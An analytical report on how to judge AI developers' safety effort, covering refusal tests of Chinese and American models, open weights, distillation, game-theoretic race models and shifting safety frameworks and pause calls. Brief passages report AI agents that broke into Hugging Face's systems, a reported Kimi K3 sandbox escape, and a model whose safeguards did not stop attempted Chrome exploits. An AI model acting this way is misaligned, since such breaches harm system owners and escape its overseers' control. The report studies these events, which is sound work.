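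This result does not contradict CAISI's figure of 94%, which is for a model from May 2025. Fangcun has a commercial interest in safety testing and Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so a second test of version 4.1 would be useful. But using the 94% to describe DeepSeek's current models means relying on evidence that is more than a year old. CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 Pro does not update that figure, because it covered only capability and cost.

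#### Language and politics

In CAISI's test of political censorship, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it answered in Chinese and 7% when it answered in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

American and Chinese testers also score this behaviour in opposite directions. CAISI treats agreement with Party positions as a fault. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek R1 and reported that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content security risk. If DeepSeek trained the model to avoid those subjects, it would probably look safer to CAICT and more censored to CAISI, so combining both results in a single safety score would make little sense.

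#### Bare model or full product

To compare safeguards in its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran American models with their developers' added protections, such as filters, but ran Chinese models without any. It warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results.

CAISI's comparison is a fair measure of what an attacker could get from each model, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. It is unfair as a measure of how well each developer trained its model, and a fairer test of that would switch off the extra protection on the American models too. CAISI switched it off when measuring capability but not when measuring refusals, so its two sets of results for Opus 4.8 describe different products.

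Small differences in scores may be meaningless. On a test of building attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint report about two weeks later.

### What open weights change

Tests of refusals are much less informative about open-weight models, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore describes its GLM-5.2 results as showing only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Concordia AI's first report found that open and closed models were about equally safe, except in biology, where open models did notably worse. But even when the released versions score equally, open models are more dangerous in the hands of someone willing to alter them.

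Two models can also have the same refusal rate and carry very different risks because one is more capable. Suppose models A and B each receive 1,000 requests for help with an attack and refuse 90% of them, so each answers 100. Only 5% of the answers from A, a weak model, would help an attacker, compared with 50% of those from B, a strong one. The table shows how many useful answers attackers get, assuming that removing the refusals does not affect the quality of the answers.

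| | With refusals | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (weak) | 5 | 50 |
| Model B (strong) | 50 | 500 |

Models A and B would both have a 90% refusal rate on a test, whether or not their weights are public. With those refusals in place, A gives attackers 5 useful answers and B gives them 50. If A's weights are public, an attacker who knows how to alter a model can remove its refusals and get 50 useful answers, as many as B gives when it runs only on its developer's servers. If B's weights are public as well, the same attacker can get 500 from B.

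Open models soon gain the strong capabilities of closed ones. In its first public analysis of this gap, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Software owners therefore had roughly four months in which attackers could get those capabilities only through services with a company's safeguards. Axios reports that Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws, which makes the problem more pressing.

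### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of effort

The link between a model's behaviour and its developer's safety investment is weaker still, because a model can look safe in some tests when it merely lacks ability. For example, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 attempts on the Chrome software, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. A test that counted only successful attacks would make Kimi K3 look safer than the American models with their safeguards switched off. Yet the testers found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting the attacks.

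A developer can also copy another model's refusals instead of working out for itself what its model should refuse. In distillation, a company trains one model on another's outputs. If those outputs include refusals of dangerous requests, the new model will learn to refuse similar requests. CAISI (2026) lists a price of $4.50 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so 50,000 refusals of 200 tokens each would cost $45, plus a few dollars for the questions. The company would still have to pay for training, but it would not need a team of experts to write the answers.

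Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of distilling Claude on a large scale, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. A Chinese model's good score on ordinary harmful questions could therefore partly reflect Anthropic's safety investment, though the accusation does not show that any of these developers copied Claude's refusals or did so in place of their own safety work.

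A model's bad behaviour in tests does not prove that its developer invests little in safety. A company could spend heavily on research into how models work, or on monitoring the AI agents its own staff use, without making its chatbot refuse any more requests. It might also decide that refusing to help with cybersecurity does more harm than good, because defenders need the same help as attackers. Z.ai could defend some of GLM-5.2's answers on those grounds, though the argument is harder to make for sensitive biology.

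Resistance to many different attacks is probably better evidence of effort than refusal of plain requests. To build it, a developer has to keep finding new attacks and training the model against them, while copied refusals may fail when an attacker changes the wording. Claude and GPT's consistently high scores for resistance in Concordia AI's tests don't show how much Anthropic and OpenAI spent, but they are decent evidence that the two companies have done work that most other developers, including some very rich American ones, have not.

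## Models of how a race affects safety effort

Competition is the usual explanation for why a developer does less safety work than it could afford. The argument is that safety work takes time or makes a model less capable, while the first developer to build a much more powerful model gains the most, partly at its rivals' expense. Each developer therefore does less safety work than it would if it could trust the others to do the same.

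*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, with A's payoff first.

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A cuts its tests | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 12 by cutting its tests and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 4 by cutting too and 2 by testing alone. A does better by cutting in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore cut and get 4 each, though they would get 10 each if both tested thoroughly.

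### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

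A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Choosing a level just below s − d would give the follower a payoff of about s − d, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does better by overtaking if s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

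The leader sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Going above d/e would give the follower a reason to overtake, and going below it would only add risk. This matches the paper's formula, which can be written more briefly as min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If the lead also grows to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

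The follower loses this race, but the threat that it will cut corners keeps the leader's safety level low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the follower chooses a safety level 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety level is 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's. An enforceable promise of complete safety would benefit both teams, raising the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

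More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and finds that firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. It also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

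Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, the developer with the best score always wins, and safety work never improves the product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company that expected to pay most of the damages itself would have more reason to be careful.

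### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

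| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither side's capability gains little from a small cut in safety, because its rival's score could be anywhere. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The winner is then careless only when both teams are weak, which is unlikely when µ is large. If both capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut safety when the race is close, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

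Public information is sometimes safer. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, the same formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who model races between countries, drop the assumption that the best performance always wins. In their model, better performance raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10 and 99% at 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

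Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show how secrecy can also cause a race. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it isn't an independent test.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more positive about openness. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what society can safely handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when the danger is high, only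 restraint is stable.

In this model, only the leader shows restraint. It stops at a chosen distance above the safe level and waits while the follower keeps racing to catch up. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The two models reach different conclusions about information mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use what they know only to undercut each other on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up. That seems closer to today's industry, in which companies release new AI systems every few months. Armstrong and colleagues' older model may better fit a final sprint, if one ever happens.

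### Better safety techniques can buy more speed

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the results of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, including Emery-Xu, of what happens when a discovery makes AI easier to control. A developer can use the discovery to make its planned model safer, or to build a more powerful model at the same risk as before. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful model, and can eliminate the safety benefit.

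Armstrong and colleagues' model can produce the same effect. Suppose the leader has a safety level of 0.4 and the follower 0.2, and a new technique gives both teams 0.1 more safety without reducing performance. The gap between them is unchanged, so both teams trade the extra safety for performance and end up at their original safety levels.

A larger breakthrough does help. If the technique gives both teams 0.3 of safety without slowing them down, the follower has nothing left to cut once it reaches 0.3. The leader can now choose 0.5 without losing, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, beyond which extra performance is too expensive to pursue. Small improvements in safety therefore help most when developers are already going as fast as they can.

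In less extreme cases, developers speed up enough to cancel only part of the safety benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three competing labs that have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. The 75% figure is a scenario assumption, not an estimate of the real risk.

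*Notes on risk compensation* argues that this effect is probably weak for now, because safety concerns aren't yet holding developers back very much. It could become much stronger once fear of an accident is the main thing stopping a company from using a more powerful system. A company could then spend more on safety and still release a model that is no safer than the last one, so the extra spending would not show up in outcome measures.

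### When rules help and when they don't

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that regulation is useful only under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a developer that ignores safety works *v* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of losing everything. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race, only the final prize matters. If two developers are both careful, each gets a payoff of 1. If both are careless, they finish faster and each gets v, but with probability p they lose everything, so the average payoff is v(1 − p). Both are better off being careful if this is less than 1, which means p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

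Careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is higher than that. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, worth 2v(1 − p), and leaves its rival with nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, a careless developer earns a total of 3v(1 − p) over one encounter with each, while a careful one earns 1. The careful developer therefore earns more only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

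If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though all developers would gain from being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation lowers the average payoff because the extra speed is worth the risk.

That last result is easy to misuse because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' payoffs, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A 30% chance of a disaster that killed members of the public would be unacceptable even if it raised the developers' average payoff. In long races, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and careful strategies do better. Even then, Han and colleagues find cases in which rules would prevent worthwhile risks.

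Gan's model suggests that a rule about safety effort may achieve much less than a rule about speed. In the model, three racing labs go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months. If they moved at the speed that is best for them as a group, this would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed, would cut the risk only to 54%.

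In Gan's model, labs race because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and because delay lowers its chance of winning. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as a rule binding all the labs would require. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

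There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The chance of a setback was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

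Both of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later analysis suggested that they were reacting to their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players also took more risks when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The findings may not apply to AI developers, because the participants weren't running companies with lawyers, customers and safety teams.

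### The case against a race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think the most likely explanation is that unsafe drugs cost their makers a lot. Customers avoid a company with a bad record, injured people sue it, and regulators can fine it or keep its products off the market.

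These pressures can reverse the result of the two-developer example. Suppose a company that cuts its tests expects to lose 3 through lawsuits, fines and lost sales. Cutting then earns 9 instead of 12 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 4 if the rival cuts. Testing earns 10 and 2 in the same two cases, so it is the better choice in both, and the companies compete in other ways.

Being first may also be worth less than the race argument assumes. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, but it can also make them wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experience.

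AI development may also have no finish line. Companies that compete repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier than in a single contest. They also employ people who don't want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues assume companies seek only profit in order to examine the worst case, but say they don't find this assumption plausible.

Some safety work also makes a better product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes safety as an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent. It says many safety measures are likely to involve some tradeoff, but certain design choices could improve both safety and performance. For example, a company that stops attackers from hijacking its agent has an additional selling point for customers such as banks.

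With a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses much more safety. Suppose a unit of safety reduces performance by only half a unit, because the work also makes the product more reliable. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If a unit of safety reduces performance by 0.2 or less, the leader chooses complete safety. This differs from the free technique described earlier because each further cut in safety now adds less performance, so developers are less tempted to undercut a rival.

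Askell and colleagues doubt that market forces, liability law and regulation give AI developers enough incentive to invest in safety. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster could cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much less. Regulators may lack the expertise to write good rules, and AI may improve faster than courts and legislatures can respond.

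The argument that competition won't cause a race to the bottom is much stronger for some safety work than for other work, because customers notice when an agent deletes their files, but not whether its developer tested how much the model helps beginners make a pathogen. Even for visible harms, the pressure depends on how a company makes money from AI, which CNAS (2026) notes could create either more or less demand for safety.

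### What each view predicts

The table compares what should happen if competition is the main influence on safety effort with what should happen if customers, liability and regulation matter more.

| | If competition matters most | If customers, liability and regulation matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Do less when the nearest rival catches up | Do more when they have more to lose from an accident, however close their rivals are |
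| Followers | Do less than the leader, especially when close behind | Do about as much as a leader with similar customers and legal duties |
| Firms in different countries | Do less when the gap between them narrows or relations worsen | Differ as long as their laws and customers differ |

The models disagree about followers that are far behind. If everyone can see the gap, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a distant follower will be more careful than a close one, because it has little hope of winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. Public benchmarks and leaderboards make the first situation more realistic for AI, although companies can still hide their best models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that, among countries, a weak or only moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology unless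 it catches up with the leader.

The race argument also implies that American developers should respond more to one another than to China for as long as their closest competitors are American. Suppose an American leader has a domestic rival 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival 0.3 behind with enmity of 1. Dividing the lead by the enmity (d/e) limits the leader's safety to 0.2 for the domestic rival and 0.3 for the Chinese one. The domestic rival therefore sets the limit, even though relations with the Chinese company are much worse. The Chinese company would lower the limit only if it came within 0.2 of the leader.

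Competition with China could still affect American safety work by influencing US regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments put off binding rules when they see AI as an arms race, even as they continue to praise responsible AI. If so, a race between countries would weaken one of the pressures that might otherwise keep companies careful. A test that treated competition and regulation as separate causes would miss this effect.

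The price of computing power also complicates comparisons between countries. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending on whether extra computing does more for safety or for performance. By making computing more expensive, American limits on chip exports could therefore raise or lower Chinese developers' safety effort.

Openness might reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the speed that is best for the group, because none of them can get ahead. The Chinese practice of releasing model weights is only partly open in this sense, because a company can release a model months after training it and keep its methods private. Gan's result also leaves out foreign rivals.

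Comparing developers at a single point in time is a poor way to test these predictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. Under the race argument, their lead over most other developers could explain this, but so could the fact that they have more to lose from a scandal than most of their rivals, and more money than any Chinese start-up.

Following one developer over time would be more informative. If it shortens its safety tests soon after a rival releases a strong model, while its legal duties and customers stay the same, that supports the race argument. If it tests more after a new law takes effect, while its rivals are as close as before, that supports the other view. This also avoids much of the difficulty of comparing Chinese and American disclosures, if the company keeps reporting in the same way.

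The type of safety work a developer cuts would also help show how competition affects its safety effort. If competition is strong and customers punish only the failures they can see, a company under pressure would probably protect its filters and reliability testing and cut research on severe risks. Total safety spending could hide this shift whether it rose or fell.

If the leader paused, that would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which self-interested leaders stop once the danger is high enough, even while their followers keep racing. It would count against Armstrong and colleagues' model if a rival were close behind.

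## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Outsiders can track a company's safety commitments over time by comparing each published version of its safety framework with the last. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Yet in the same year, Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public, and OpenAI stopped some of its training.

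### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

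The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to follow the industry recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These recommendations include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously required for its future models.

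The earlier promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain situations.

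| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Precautions at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
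| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace or dramatically speed up a large, top-tier research team in a field where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. The second promise also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Chinese developers publish very little about severe risks. If one of them built a highly capable model, Anthropic might be unable to confirm that the promise's condition was met, even if that developer had been careful.

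Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

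This is unusually direct evidence for the race argument, although a company has an incentive to blame its rivals rather than its own reluctance to stop. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected pressure later, so the change is poor evidence that a rival had already forced it to cut any safety work.

Williams and Freund report another reason for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also stress that the company kept all its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy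 v3*, objects that Anthropic will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

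Judging each adjustment by how much it adds to the overall risk can let small increases accumulate. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each could plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 14%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

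The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner because it comes from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. Across the industry, reviewers saw policies that a company need not apply strictly when its competitors do not apply similar practices.

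Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents confirm the conditions about competitors.

Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not appear in this account of weakened safety commitments because they had no published frameworks to weaken. Counting broken or weakened promises would therefore unfairly make the most transparent companies look the worst.

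### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also made its once-mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. Under the race argument, we would expect such cuts, especially in work that customers don't notice.

However, the length of a review is an imperfect measure of how much testing was done. OpenAI had begun to combine automated tests with in-depth reviews, and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, so a shorter review could cover more questions than a long one did in 2023. Automation helps much less with experiments that test whether beginners can use a model to do something dangerous, because the participants need time to learn and try.

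OpenAI's recent conduct has been quite different from what these earlier reports describe. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also stopped research models from running code or using tools with internet access until it had built a more secure way to do so, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A significant number of projects were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI expects staff to stop suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The company acknowledged significant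 costs and delays to its frontier research.

### Models that companies held back

Developers have sometimes restricted their best products despite competition. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. In some cases, Mythos Preview could find and exploit a flaw for under $50 a run. Epoch AI later estimated that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Few rivals could have matched it, so a general release might have been worth a great deal to Anthropic.

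Anthropic's large lead and the greater danger of Mythos compared with earlier models explain its caution equally well. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race predicts that a large lead makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. But because the lead and the danger increased together, nobody can tell from this one release which mattered more to Anthropic.

Governments can also slow a leading developer. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, on general sale. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, so the resulting delay was not a voluntary investment in safety.

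GPT-6 Astra is a better test of restraint because OpenAI had a strong rival. In August the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards, before it knew how dangerous the model was. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra's cyber capabilities before release. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

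Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes the two companies moving in opposite directions on the same day. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's strongest cyber features for trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, released new models that intervened 85% less often in medical and biology questions. Some users would also see about 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity sessions.

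A safeguard can intervene less often and still protect as well. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. A better filter that blocked only 150 requests would cut interventions by 85% while still blocking all 50. A less sensitive filter could also cut interventions by 85% but miss most of the dangerous requests. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that customers influence its safeguards, but they don't show whether safety suffered.

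Outside access has also grown during the race. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own scheme two months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he encourages it by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

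Amodei has an interest in believing this, and OpenAI had its own reason to seek outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. The record of imitation is longer for safety frameworks, which 11 other companies adopted after Anthropic did. But many of those companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, so governments deserve some of the credit.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became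 necessary. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

OpenAI endorsed the aim in similarly cautious terms, saying in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Such endorsements commit a company to very little. The Future of Life Institute found that earlier calls for a pause from the leading developers all depended on many companies in the United States and China stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the developers offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

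Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and asked for slower progress now. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
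2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Only the first step avoids the collective action problem, and it doesn't slow development by itself. It would make the later steps easier, because a company is more likely to keep to a speed limit if outsiders can tell whether its rivals are cheating. It is less clear what to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

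In November, Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on using AI to build more powerful AI. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

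How true this is would depend on the details of the rules. Audits and evaluators have fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion, but 25% of the budget of one spending $200 million. A limit on the pace of development that applied only to the most capable models would constrain the leaders first, though it could also preserve their ranking.

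Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and the company promised to admit evaluators before any law required it. Both count a little against the charge. But a company can sincerely want safety and still profit from the rules it proposes, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rules are good.

### China as a reason not to slow down

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks once estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees. He ties slower progress at home to stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and wants the United States to act against chip smuggling, model theft and unauthorised distillation.

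In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examined the effects of a one-sided American slowdown. It estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, from published ideas and from efficiency gains that others have already proved possible.

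Suppose American companies keep developing models at full speed but wait an extra six months before releasing them. If Chinese developers could still learn from the unreleased models, they would stay about six and a half months behind the frontier and almost match the models Americans could buy. If they could learn only from released models, they would fall another six months behind the frontier, but their distance from the released models would stay the same. The outcome depends on how much they learn from public products and how much through leaks, theft and hiring.

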